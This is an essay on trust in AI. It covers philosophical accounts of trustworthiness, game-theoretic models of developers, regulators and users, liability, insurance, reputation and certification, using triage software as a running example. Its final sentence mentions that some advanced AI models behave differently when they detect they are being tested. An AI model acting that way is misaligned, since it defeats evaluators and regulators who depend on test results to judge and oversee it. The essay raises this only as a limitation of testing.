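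Dong-yong Choi objected that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation is conditional. A satnav ought to guide drivers only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so one that nobody installs has breached nothing. The reply deals with the uninstalled satnav, but not with the larger worry that failing to fulfil a function is different from wronging someone. A satnav that ought to find the route and doesn't is faulty, whereas a friend who ought to hold the ladder and doesn't has wronged the person standing on it. Functions seem to supply the first kind of "ought", and the objection was about the second.

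Rune Nyrup and J. Adam Carter raised a different problem, which is that a system can perform its function well and still work against its users' interests. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. It may do this very well while spreading conspiracy theories, and this success helps explain why such systems exist. It therefore fulfils both its design function and its etiological function, so the function-based account seems to make it highly trustworthy. Nyrup thinks that simple tools such as knives make the account look better than it is, because a knife's function usually matches its user's interests. Companies build many AI products to serve someone other than the user.

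Nyrup also compares two recommender systems. One company designs its system to hold attention and reduce political polarisation, but the system reduces polarisation only slightly. Another company designs its system only to hold attention, and it succeeds. The second system counts as more trustworthy because it fulfils its only function while the first falls short on one of its two, which is surely the wrong way round.

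Kelp and Simion accept part of this but narrow the claim. YouTube's system may be fully trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function and so no disposition to meet such an obligation. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a killing the boss ordered. In their view, moral norms affect whether and how people should use the system, but not how trustworthy it is.

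Kelp and Simion also reject Nyrup's alternative, that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. On this view, diagnostic software would take on some of the duties of a doctor who makes diagnoses. They object that factory machines have also replaced people, and it seems implausible that moral norms apply to those machines.

Their position is consistent, but it doesn't help viewers much. Viewers who trust a recommender trust it to suggest something worth watching, not to keep them up late. Its trustworthiness at holding their attention is no reason to trust its suggestions. The same problem affects systemic trust. A patient who believes that safeguards keep triage software within acceptable limits also needs to ask who finds those limits acceptable. If the hospital set them to save money, the safeguards could keep the software within them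 and still not protect her.

### Goodwill in the people around the AI

Fei Song (2024) proposes in *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* that trustworthy AI requires reliable technology, designers and companies who keep their commitments out of goodwill, and well-established social systems for the use of AI. On this account, goodwill is still a condition of trust, but the triage software itself only has to be reliable. The patient trusts the whole network, which includes people who can care what happens to her.

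Kelp and Simion object that a network could no more plausibly betray someone than software could, so Song's account has no advantage there. Song could reply that the people in the network do the betraying. Kelp and Simion's second objection is harder to answer. A network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every component is reliable, and Song's account implies that people should trust it anyway. For example, the hospitals that share scans with a developer might happen to treat few patients from one ethnic group, and the software could then serve that group worse without anyone being careless or unkind.

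Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, revise the account and add fairness to what a network needs. They divide the network into the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal systems that deal with harm. Each part should have certain attributes, such as reliability for the technology and competence for the professionals. A network that does well on some attributes and badly on others is hard to judge under this account.

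A simple average lets strengths hide a serious weakness. Suppose a network gets scores between 0 and 1 on seven attributes, with 0.6 for reliability and 1 for everything else. Its average is 0.94, although the software is often wrong. Ranking the attributes in strict order of importance lets a small lead on the first attribute outweigh a serious weakness in another. If reliability comes first, a network that scores 0.96 on it ranks above one that scores 0.95, even if nobody in the higher-ranked network knows how to use the software.

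Song and colleagues combine the two methods. They rank the attributes and set a minimum for each, which can be stricter in medicine than in sorting job applications. They add up the values only if the network reaches the minimum on every high-priority attribute:

*V* = Σ *uⱼ*(*aⱼ*), if *aⱼ* ≥ *τⱼ* for every high-priority attribute *j*; otherwise the network is untrustworthy.

Here *aⱼ* is the network's score on attribute *j*, *τⱼ* is the minimum, and *uⱼ* converts the score into a value. For reliability, they suggest squaring the score. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 then lowers the value from about 0.90 to 0.81, so a small drop in a high score lowers the value by almost twice as much. They admit that the minimums may be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest having experts, developers and regulators agree on them.

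Song and colleagues apply the method to two imagined systems for detecting breast cancer. The first is about 95% accurate across different groups of patients, but its developers show no clear commitment to fairness or transparency, its doctors lack training, and the law on liability is undeveloped. The second is less than 70% accurate, but its developers are committed to fairness and open about its faults, and the law provides well for anyone the system harms. They judge both networks untrustworthy, and the second more so, because it fails on reliability, which they rank highest.

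They expect some readers to prefer the second system, and suggest that adjusting the formula could reverse the order. But the formula gives no value to a network that misses a minimum, so changing how it converts scores into values would not be enough to do this. They also allow that the second network could be trustworthy if its developers state its limits clearly and a good liability scheme protects users. That is sensible, but the verdict then depends heavily on how one describes the job. Software that is too inaccurate to diagnose cancer might still be good enough to suggest which scans deserve another look.

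The revised account doesn't make clear whether trust requires goodwill. Song and colleagues propose to assess companies by their transparency, fairness and compliance with regulation, but a company could meet all three standards purely from fear of fines. They also list goodwill as an attribute but don't explain how to measure it. If goodwill is optional, the account comes close to systemic trust, and the objection about prediction applies again. If goodwill is necessary, patients can't trust a network whose developer behaves well only because the law forces it to, however well the law works.

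It is also unclear where such a network ends. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that public trust in generative AI also depends on politicians, the media and universities, among others. Their network explains what influences people's trust, not what would justify it. For example, a newspaper story can make patients distrust triage software without changing how the software ranks scans.

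### Institutions that respond to moral facts

Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, think earlier accounts face a dilemma. Either only full agents can be trustworthy, so calling AI trustworthy makes no sense, or trustworthiness is just reliability, so a good hammer is trustworthy too. They try to avoid both results by treating an AI system as part of the institution that uses it. They consider the system trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both.

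Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide who qualifies for help with rent. The office is competent if the software applies the income limit correctly. One claimant is over the limit only because the software has counted money that her violent partner controls. If the office can recognise that this matters and reconsider her case, it is responsive as well. The account covers only decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm. Triage software arguably makes such decisions, because it determines whose scan gets urgent attention, but a chatbot that summarises a report does not.

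A critic might say that responding to moral facts is just reliability over a wider range of cases. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) also hold that an account based only on knowledge of performance can hardly separate trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI. Song and colleagues report that Zanotti and colleagues add requirements such as fairness, privacy and accountability, but object that people, rather than algorithms, would have to meet several of these. Purves and colleagues avoid that objection because their assessment already includes the institution.

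Purves and colleagues' condition about public evidence is more unusual. Kelp and Simion argue that a trustworthy person remains trustworthy even if someone fills the neighbourhood with misleading evidence against them. On that view, an agency that does excellent work in secret deserves trust, although nobody is in a position to trust it. Purves and colleagues would not call the agency's system trustworthy. Their condition suits claimants, who can act only on what they can find out, but it treats part of what makes trust warranted as part of being trustworthy.

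### Discretion and the people who invite trust

Philip Nickel, a philosopher of technology, bases his account of trust in medical AI on the transfer of discretionary authority. A clinician trusts an AI system when she is willing to let it settle questions that matter in practice, because she expects both that it will perform well and that it should. For example, a radiologist who used to decide which scan to open first might let triage software decide instead.

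In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone, Sam Baron, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, compares this to giving a lawyer power of attorney. Expectations about what a product should do come largely from what its makers have said it will do. A driver whose car breaks down may feel betrayed by the car, but Baron thinks that only the manufacturer or the designer could have betrayed them.

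Nickel similarly places the moral obligation on the people who design and deploy the software. By inviting clinicians to hand over a decision to the software, they take on a duty to make sure it can be trusted with that decision. The clinician usually doesn't meet these people, so Nickel compares her to a concert-goer who forms an opinion of a composer only through the music.

This helps distinguish the actuary from the radiologist. Both may make the same prediction about the triage software, but the developer has asked only the radiologist to hand over part of her job. If the developer's claims about the software were careless, the radiologist can complain that the developer misled her into giving up a decision that was hers, while the actuary may only have quoted the wrong price.

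An invitation to trust covers only certain uses. If the hospital's managers start using the software's records to compare how fast the radiologists work, they are exploiting trust that the radiologists gave for another purpose. Nickel wants clinicians to ask which question they are handing over to the software, whether they have good reasons to, and whether the software's authority stays within its proper limits. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot about drug doses after its developer has clearly warned against doing so may be relying on the chatbot, but the developer did not invite them to trust it for that purpose.

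The account fits patients less well than clinicians. The patient never had authority over the queue, so she could not give it away. Her claim is mostly against the hospital, which invited her to have her scan there and chose how to sort it. Al could also accept nearly everything Nickel describes and call it reliance on software combined with trust in people. Nickel leaves open whether trust in AI reduces to trust in the people behind it, so much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call trust in AI.

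### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

Many modern AI systems are opaque, in that even their developers can't say exactly why they produce a particular answer. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that this need not prevent people from trusting them. Some kinds of trust plausibly require an explanation, but on Baron's account the kinds appropriate for AI do not.

In the interview, Baron defends the simpler claim that people can rely on a system without an explanation. Researchers can measure how often a diagnostic program is right by comparing its answers with the diseases patients turn out to have. They can repeat this in America, Australia and Europe without looking inside the program. Baron also imagines somebody who finds an alien object in a field and gets recipes from it that suit their taste. After enough good dinners, they can reasonably rely on the object,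 even if it's impossible in principle to explain how it works. An explanation would make it easier to rely on the object but isn't necessary.

Ning Fan replied that an opaque system is not an appropriate object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, partly defends Baron. If an unexplainable system has a record good enough to support predictions, Robertson thinks the case for trusting it is stronger than Fan allows.

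Whether trust is justified therefore depends heavily on the record of past performance. The finder of the alien object has an unusually good record to go on, because they taste every failure themselves, a bad dinner does them little harm, and the object presumably doesn't change. Triage software has none of these advantages, so its record supports trust only if somebody collects the errors properly and checks that they come from the version now in use. Safeguards can also partly substitute for an explanation of how the model works. For example, a test on scans from portable machines may reveal a fault that no one could have found by studying the model's millions of settings.

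But a good record cannot replace an explanation for every purpose. Philosopher's Zone also discusses a person who learns that they owe the government a large welfare debt, calculated by an AI system. Baron says this person needs an explanation that would let them challenge the decision. If the system is right 99% of the time, the debt is probably correct, but they can't tell from that figure whether their case is in the other 1% or how to prove it. Simion and Kelp's rejected credit applicant has much the same problem. Opacity seems to be a bigger obstacle to holding somebody responsible for what a system did than to predicting what it will do.

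### A ladder, an app and a hidden flaw

Three cases help show what each account can explain. The first is a sound ladder that has never failed its owner. The second is a free news app that people use to stay informed. It reliably shows them whatever will earn the most from advertisers, so it works well for the company that runs it but not for its users. The third is a home heart monitor that carries a certifier's mark. The maker's tests found that the monitor misses a dangerous rhythm in some older users, and the maker left those tests out of the file it sent to the certifier.

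| Account | Sound ladder | App that serves its advertisers | Monitor with a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust as a reason to act | Owners can only rely on it | Users can only rely on it, but can trust or blame its developer | The maker betrayed its customers |
| Function-based obligations | Trustworthy as a ladder | Trustworthy at earning money, though not at informing people | The monitor fails its function, and perhaps betrays those it fails |
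| Goodwill in the network | Reliable | Untrustworthy if its developer lacks goodwill | The maker lacked the goodwill that the network needed |
| Institutional model | Not covered | Not covered | Not strictly covered, but the public evidence was false |
| Discretionary authority | The ladder has no decisions to make | Depends on what the developer invited users to expect | The maker invited trust that it knew the monitor did not deserve |

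The objection applies most easily to the ladder, whose owner has only a well-founded prediction and needs nothing more. The function-based account allows the owner to trust the ladder, but it would also allow trust in any other tool that works, so trust in an AI system would be no different from trust in those tools.

The app shows that being able to predict behaviour isn't enough for trust. A user who understands how the app makes money can predict its behaviour very well, but the better they understand it, the less they should trust it to keep them informed. Song's account attributes this to the developer's lack of goodwill. But a law could make an app serve its users well without changing how its developer felt about them.

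Comparing the heart monitor's maker with an honest one shows what makes this case different. The honest maker runs proper tests and reports every result, but its monitor has the same flaw because nobody could have found it at the time. Both monitors miss the same rhythm in the same number of people. The honest maker's customers may be hurt and angry, and may be entitled to compensation, but they have little reason to feel betrayed. The other maker's customers do have reason to feel betrayed, even if their monitors never made a mistake. They may have slept soundly for a year only because the maker hid something they would have wanted to know.

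The function-based account doesn't explain this difference, since both monitors fail at the same task equally often, and a monitor that never failed its owner has done what it was supposed to do for them. Al's and Nickel's accounts explain it better, because both are about what the people behind a product owe to those who depend on it. Song's account can explain it too, but may require more than the case does, since a customer can think that the maker cares only about profit and still expect it to report its test results honestly. If it doesn't, it has broken an obligation to her, whether or not she believed that it wished her well. Hawley's account fits this quite closely, since the maker committed itself to providing an honest file when it applied for the mark.

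The maker is the main betrayer in this case. The monitor has betrayed no one, and the certifier was deceived along with the customers. If the certifier had promised to run its own tests but merely copied the maker's figures, it would have betrayed the customers too, because it would have broken its own commitment. A doctor who recommended the monitor in good faith has probably betrayed nobody, but she may still have a duty to contact her patients.

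The objection therefore holds for only some people. Someone who believes only that penalties make dangerous flaws unlikely is in the actuary's position and merely relies on the monitor. Someone who also holds the maker and the certifier to their obligations has more than a prediction, because a failure can wrong her as well as surprise her. She need not trust the maker's character. The women who work for the employer in Potter's example can hold him to the law without thinking him trustworthy. If they trust anything, it is the arrangement that lets them take him to court.

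## How penalties, liability and reputation act on developers

A developer that skips safety work saves money immediately and may never pay for it. Let *c* be the amount it saves, *p* the probability that somebody detects the lapse and punishes it, and *F* the penalty. A purely self-interested developer complies only if

*pF* ≥ *c*.

Suppose the developer of the triage software could save $2 million by not testing it on scans from portable machines. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to be at least $40 million to offset the saving, because 5% of $40 million is $2 million. If the chance is 25%, $8 million is enough. Many developers would run the tests anyway, but a patient who trusts the safeguards is relying on them to deter the developers who wouldn't.

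In the formula, a higher penalty and better detection are interchangeable, but in practice penalties reach their limits sooner. A start-up with assets of $10 million can't lose more than that, so with a 5% chance of detection its expected loss is at most $0.5 million, however large a fine the law allows. It would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 20%. Maximum fines that rise with a company's turnover, as under the EU AI Act, don't increase the amount the start-up can lose.

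Officials may also hesitate to impose a fine twenty times as large as the saving. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no system of governance can prevent every failure, which makes severe penalties for isolated failures hard to justify. Regulators are often more lenient with firms that followed official guidance, so a duty that looks absolute becomes something like due diligence. According to *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), higher fines may even make people less willing to punish when the law is unclear, which weakens the deterrent.

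*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the cost of a damaged reputation, *L*, so that a company complies if *p*(*F* + *L*) is greater than *c*. Its example uses India's maximum fine (*F*) of 2.5 billion rupees for failing to safeguard personal data, a reputational loss of 1 billion and a compliance cost (*c*) of 100 million a year. A company would comply if *p*, the chance that a breach both happens and leads to a penalty, were above about 3%. But if a careless company suffered a breach in one year out of ten, the authorities would have to catch and punish about 29% of breaches to reach that threshold. The figures are illustrative, but they support the conclusion that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

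### Why a regulator may not inspect

So far *p* has been fixed, but a regulator has to decide how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. If every developer complied, inspections would find nothing, and a regulator trying to save money would stop them, leaving developers with no reason to comply.

Game theorists call this the inspection game. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes how fully rational players would play it. Each side could exploit the other if it were predictable, so both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. Developers break the rules with probability *k*/*r*, where *k* is the cost of an inspection and *r* is what the regulator gains by catching a violator, such as public credit or a bigger budget. The regulator inspects with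 probability *c*/*F*.

The penalty affects only how often the regulator inspects. If a developer saves $2 million by breaking the rules and the fine is $40 million, the regulator inspects 5% of the time, just enough to meet the deterrence condition. Doubling the fine halves inspections to 2.5% and does not change the violation rate. If an inspection costs $100,000 and catching a violator is worth $400,000 to the regulator, a quarter of developers break the rules regardless of the fine.

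Rauhut and Junker tested the theory in a laboratory in Leipzig with 196 people. Half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a possible thief. A theft earned 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. Under the theory, people would steal half the time at either penalty, and inspections would fall from 83% to 20% at the higher one. In the experiment, the higher penalty reduced both theft and inspections, with a stronger effect on theft. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people don't reason as far ahead as the theory assumes. A developer with lawyers and years of dealings with one regulator may reason further ahead than these volunteers did, so fines may deter it less.

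Since violations equal *k*/*r*, rewarding regulators for catching violators should reduce violations. But Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations if the inspector can commit to a policy before the others act.

### An evolutionary game of trust

Evolutionary game theory assumes that players copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating what to do. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) applies it to the puzzle about fines. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses it to model the people who depend on the product as well.

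The model has three populations. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or don't use it. Developers build it safely, at extra cost, or unsafely. Regulators either enforce the rules, also at a cost, or are lax. In each encounter a user, a developer and a regulator meet, and what each gets depends on all three choices. Regulators earn money only when users adopt AI, as they would if a tax on AI sales funded them.

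The table uses the paper's values for cheap regulation. Adoption is worth 4 to the developer and the regulator, and safe AI is worth 4 to the user. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. Punishment costs an unsafe developer 1.5 and the regulator another 0.5. The table also assumes that unsafe AI does the user harm worth 0.4.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
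|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Lax | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stays away | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stays away | Safe | Lax | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stays away | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stays away | Unsafe | Lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strategies spread by imitation. From time to time a player looks at a random member of its own population and copies that member's strategy with probability

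1 / (1 + *e*^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is how much better the other player is doing and *β* is how strongly payoffs influence imitation. With *β* at 0.1, a regulator that earns nothing and looks at one that earns 3.5 copies it with a probability of 59%, so worse strategies sometimes spread by luck. Players also switch at random on rare occasions, which lets a strategy that has died out return. Alalawi and colleagues calculate how much of the time the populations spend in each combination of strategies. They also analyse infinitely large populations, in which luck plays no part.

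If *x* is the share of users who trust and *z* the share of regulators that enforce, a developer is better off building safely when *xzF* is greater than *c*. This is the deterrence condition with *xz* in place of *p*. With the values above, *xz* must exceed a third.

But whatever users and developers do, a lax regulator's payoff is at least 0.5 higher than that of one that enforces, and a larger fine for developers would not change that. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop spending on safety. Users keep adopting AI only if even unsafe AI benefits them.

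Alalawi and colleagues test two remedies. In one, governments reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. If the reward is 2 and all users trust AI, regulators gain from enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers are safe, regulators have too few violators to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. In some simulations this cycle repeats indefinitely while users continue to trust AI. The paper also lists as stable, in one case, an outcome where all users trust AI and all developers are safe without enforcement. This looks like a mistake, because any developer could then gain 0.5 by cutting safety.

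Rewards don't create trust if unsafe AI harms users. In the model, when nobody adopts AI, a developer that pays for safety loses 0.5, as does a regulator that enforces, and a user who tries the product loses 0.4. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so adoption stays at zero.

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a record of enforcing the rules. These conditional users avoid AI while regulators are lax, so they risk nothing and their strategy can spread by chance. Once it is common, a regulator that starts to enforce earns 3 instead of nothing, even without a reward, and developers then do better by complying. Regulators also have a reason to keep enforcing after everyone complies, since they would lose their users if they stopped. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, it costs regulators more than they earn from adoption, so conditional trust cannot sustain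 it. Conditional users may then also miss out on unsafe AI that would still have done them some good.

The good outcome depends heavily on two assumptions: that users can see whether the regulator really enforces the rules, and that the regulator's income depends on those users. A regulator with a fixed budget loses no income when users stay away. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI. They also want a register of models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system, and suggest that evaluators register their tests in advance. A hospital can act as a conditional user by refusing to buy software that no effective regulator has examined, but a patient can hardly do this.

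### Language models as players

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies a later model to the control of AI-generated misinformation and finds a similar weakness. In the model, regulators tend to stop acting as regulation becomes more expensive, and they return to regulating when the benefits of doing so increase.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game from *Trust AI Regulation?*, with the payoffs described in words. Newer models have since replaced both. In each game, three copies of one model played the user, the developer and the regulator.

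In single rounds with GPT-4o, conditional trust increased trust and compliance. With Mistral Large, it reduced both. Mistral Large's users, developers and regulators mostly chose trust, safety and enforcement when trust was unconditional, but when it was conditional, the users withheld trust, the developers were unsafe and the regulators were lax. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation fell and then recovered.

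Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models picked up a low opinion of regulators from their training data. The results could also reflect how each model responds to a particular description of the game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that when language models simulate people, the results vary with the prompt and the sample, and some simulations are more cooperative than real people. The two models gave different answers for the same game, so their answers are better evidence about the models than about users or regulators.

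The equations have limits too, because their results follow from payoffs that researchers chose. They can show that a fine has little effect if nobody gains by enforcing it, but not how many developers comply in a real market. They also treat safety as a yes-or-no choice that the developer makes knowingly, whereas the triage software's developer may believe that the untested version is safe. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies, and that it leaves out both companies that move to countries with looser rules and users who choose among products.

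### Liability

A fine usually goes to the state, while liability compensates the person who was harmed. The liable party can be the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Whether a deployer can recover such compensation from the developer depends largely on their contract, and a large developer can often dictate the terms.

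The rules on proof matter as much as the rules on who pays. To win an ordinary negligence claim, a patient has to show that the hospital or the developer owed her a duty of care, was careless, and harmed her as a result. She may not know that software delayed her scan. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims easier to prove for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the patient must prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

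The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove it. This defence would probably protect the honest maker of the heart monitor, but it would not protect the maker that left bad test results out of its file.

Liability has its own version of the deterrence condition. Suppose the untested triage software seriously harms 20 patients, each of whom a court would award $1 million. Compensating them all would cost $20 million, ten times what the developer saved. But suppose only one patient in ten finds out what happened, half of those sue, and 40% of the lawsuits succeed. The developer then expects to pay

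20 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × $1 million = $0.4 million,

so skipping the tests is still profitable. If hospitals had to tell patients about such delays and 60% of them found out, the expected cost would rise to $2.4 million and the tests would be worth running. A disclosure rule can therefore make liability six times as strong without any change in the law on damages.

### Insurance

Insurance shifts the developer's losses to the insurer, so it encourages care only if careless developers pay more for it. An insurer that charges $2.4 million more to cover untested software restores the developer's full incentive to test, and does so before anyone is hurt. Insurance also lets patients collect from the insurer when a developer is too poor to pay damages. But a poor developer may go without insurance unless the law or its customers require it.

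AI is awkward to insure because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, an insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same software and the claims come from a shared fault, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million on average, but it has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion.

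Some insurers have excluded AI from their cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms. A hospital with such an exclusion would have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes itself or buy separate cover. Other insurers assess the product before covering it. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that pays out if an AI tool performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. A developer that wants such cover has to let an outsider test its product, and the outsider loses money if it judges badly.

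### Reputation

A company can lose future sales over a bad product, but only if buyers find out. Buyers can judge some qualities before they pay, others only after using the product for a while, and some hardly ever. A hospital can see at once how fast triage software works, and within weeks it may notice too many false alarms. But it may never notice that the software put a patient with a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue.

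If buyers can't tell good products from bad, careful developers may leave the market. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970. Suppose safe triage software is worth $100,000 to a hospital and unsafe software $40,000, and half the products are of each kind. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most $70,000. If safe software costs $80,000 to supply, its developers withdraw, and competition leaves hospitals with only the unsafe kind.

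Repeat customers who check what they buy can prevent this. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as a decision to check less often, because checking takes time or money. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to users who deal with the same developer over many rounds. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some stop buying when they find the product is unsafe. One kind of user checks every time until the developer has been safe for a few rounds in a row, then only occasionally.

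In one set of simulations, developers become safe when users can check them cheaply, even though the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1 and safety costs 0.5, so the penalty is far too small to deter anyone on its own. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one facing vigilant users sells only once in ten rounds and averages 0.39. But once developers are safe, users have less reason to pay for checks, and an unsafe developer whose customers have all stopped checking earns 3.9. Safety therefore rises and falls in cycles when checks are moderately expensive. When checks are even more expensive, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses.

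Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI will stay safe and be widely adopted only if penalties exceed the cost of safety and users can afford checks. The threat of lost sales works best when a fault soon shows up in the user's own results. It protects patients less well than hospitals, because a harmed patient may have no future purchases to withhold.

Most users will never run a check and depend on others to report what they find. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, such as journalists, as a fourth population in the game. If commentators investigate developers thoroughly and users follow their advice, unsafe developers sell nothing, even if no regulator acts. But investigations cost money, and commentators can also guess. In this model, investigating pays only if it costs less than

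*w* × (*b* + *l*),

where *w* is the chance that a guess would be wrong, *b* is what a correct recommendation earns in reputation, and *l* is what a wrong one loses. If *b* and *l* are both 4, an investigation is worth up to 4 when half of all guesses are wrong, but only 0.8 when a tenth are. Commentators therefore have least reason to investigate an industry in which nearly every product is safe, and an occasional dangerous one could go unnoticed for a long time.

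### Why regulation alone may not be enough

In the simplest account of regulated AI, a regulator sets rules for developers and certifies what they build, and users trust the product because they trust the regulator and the developer. Powers and colleagues call this a fairy tale, partly because regulators and developers have their own aims, which may not match those of users. Powers and one of those colleagues also worked on the evolutionary game, which represents these differing aims as payoffs.

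Powers and colleagues' other main reason is that regulation is slow. Governments take a long time to draft and pass laws, and courts may then take years to settle what they mean. In Europe's "cum-ex" tax scandal, for example, regulators could find the loopholes only when traders were already exploiting them. Late rules may also be too strict and block useful products, which favours large companies that can afford to stay ahead. Powers and colleagues accept that regulation works when things change slowly, and cite the link in many countries between compulsory vehicle inspections and road accidents. Triage software probably changes faster than cars but more slowly than chatbots, since its task stays the same while its versions change.

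They also argue that the effect of any rule depends on the conditions around it, which they divide into culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and technology. They compare these conditions to a field in physics, such as gravity, that acts on particles. Models usually treat such conditions as fixed, but AI now changes so fast that they propose modelling technology as an additional agent. They name the equations they would use but don't solve them for any real case, so the physics is more of an analogy than evidence.

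The practical advice from Powers and colleagues does not depend on it. They want better public education about how AI affects people, a stronger role for universities and the press, and citizens to take part in decisions about AI. Education would help users act conditionally, as the evolutionary game requires. It would help less with software whose faults even a well-informed patient cannot see.

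### When an AI system should overrule people

Penalties and lawsuits are meant to make developers careful, but developers still have to decide how far their products should obey the people who use them. In *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Maggetti (2026) argues that regulators need to consider whether AI systems should trust people, as well as whether people should trust AI systems. A system "trusts" an operator if it treats the operator's input as reliable, and "distrusts" the operator if it questions or overrides that input. Maggetti does not claim that AI has feelings or judges anyone's intentions.

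Maggetti compares two real events by imagining an AI system in each. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and investigators later found that sunlight on clouds had caused it. A fully automatic system might have begun a nuclear response. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled automatic shutdown circuits to complete a test. An AI system that could only give advice would have warned them correctly without changing the outcome.

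Maggetti concludes that whether a human or the system has the final say should depend on which error is worse. Where a false alarm would be catastrophic, a human should be able to veto the system and have protected time to think. Where failing to act is worse, as in a reactor, the system should be able to trigger a shutdown, and disabling the system should require at least two officials and immediate notice to the regulator.

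To check that the scenarios were plausible, Maggetti asked three chatbots a short question about each case and found that their answers largely agreed with the scenarios. This is weak evidence, because the chatbots were probably trained on the same accounts of Petrov and Chernobyl. The word "distrust" also adds little, because Maggetti compares the shutdown routine to a pressure-relief valve, and we can explain what a valve does without that word.

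The rule is still useful, and it can divide authority within a single product. In triage, overlooking a collapsed lung is usually much worse than reading a healthy scan too early. A hospital might therefore let the software move a scan up the queue without permission but require a radiologist to approve moving one down. Maggetti admits that the rule is harder to apply when both errors are serious, and that whether to deploy such a system at all is a political choice.

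Who has the final say also affects who should be liable. If a radiologist can overrule the software and doesn't, the developer can argue that the decision was hers. That argument is much weaker if the developer designed the software so that she couldn't overrule it. Regulators that give AI systems more authority should therefore expect developers to resist the liability that comes with it. Maggetti aims for "watchful trust", in which people rely on a system and its regulators but keep checking them. *Trust or Check?* describes much the same behaviour in users who still check occasionally after a developer has earned their trust.

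## What testing, certification and audits can tell a user

Few hospitals can test triage software as thoroughly as its developer can, and patients can't test it at all. Both can look for a certificate or a mark on the product and infer that somebody competent has checked it. The reliability of that inference depends on what happened between the test and the award of the certificate or mark.

### From a test result to a mark

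Suppose the law requires triage software to be accurate enough for its purpose. A standards committee makes that measurable by deciding that the software must flag at least 90% of collapsed lungs. Anyone can then check a product against the standard, but the standard leaves out whatever the committee overlooked or couldn't agree on, which might include accuracy on scans from portable machines.

The developer runs the software on 200 scans that show a collapsed lung, and it flags 184 of them, or 92%. This meets the 90% pass mark, but luck can greatly affect the result of a test this small. A version that flags only 88% of collapsed lungs in the long run would still reach 90% on 200 scans more than one time in five. On 2,000 scans, it would do so less than 1% of the time. The test scans may also be clearer than the hospital's own, and some advanced AI models behave differently when they detect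 signs that they are being tested.

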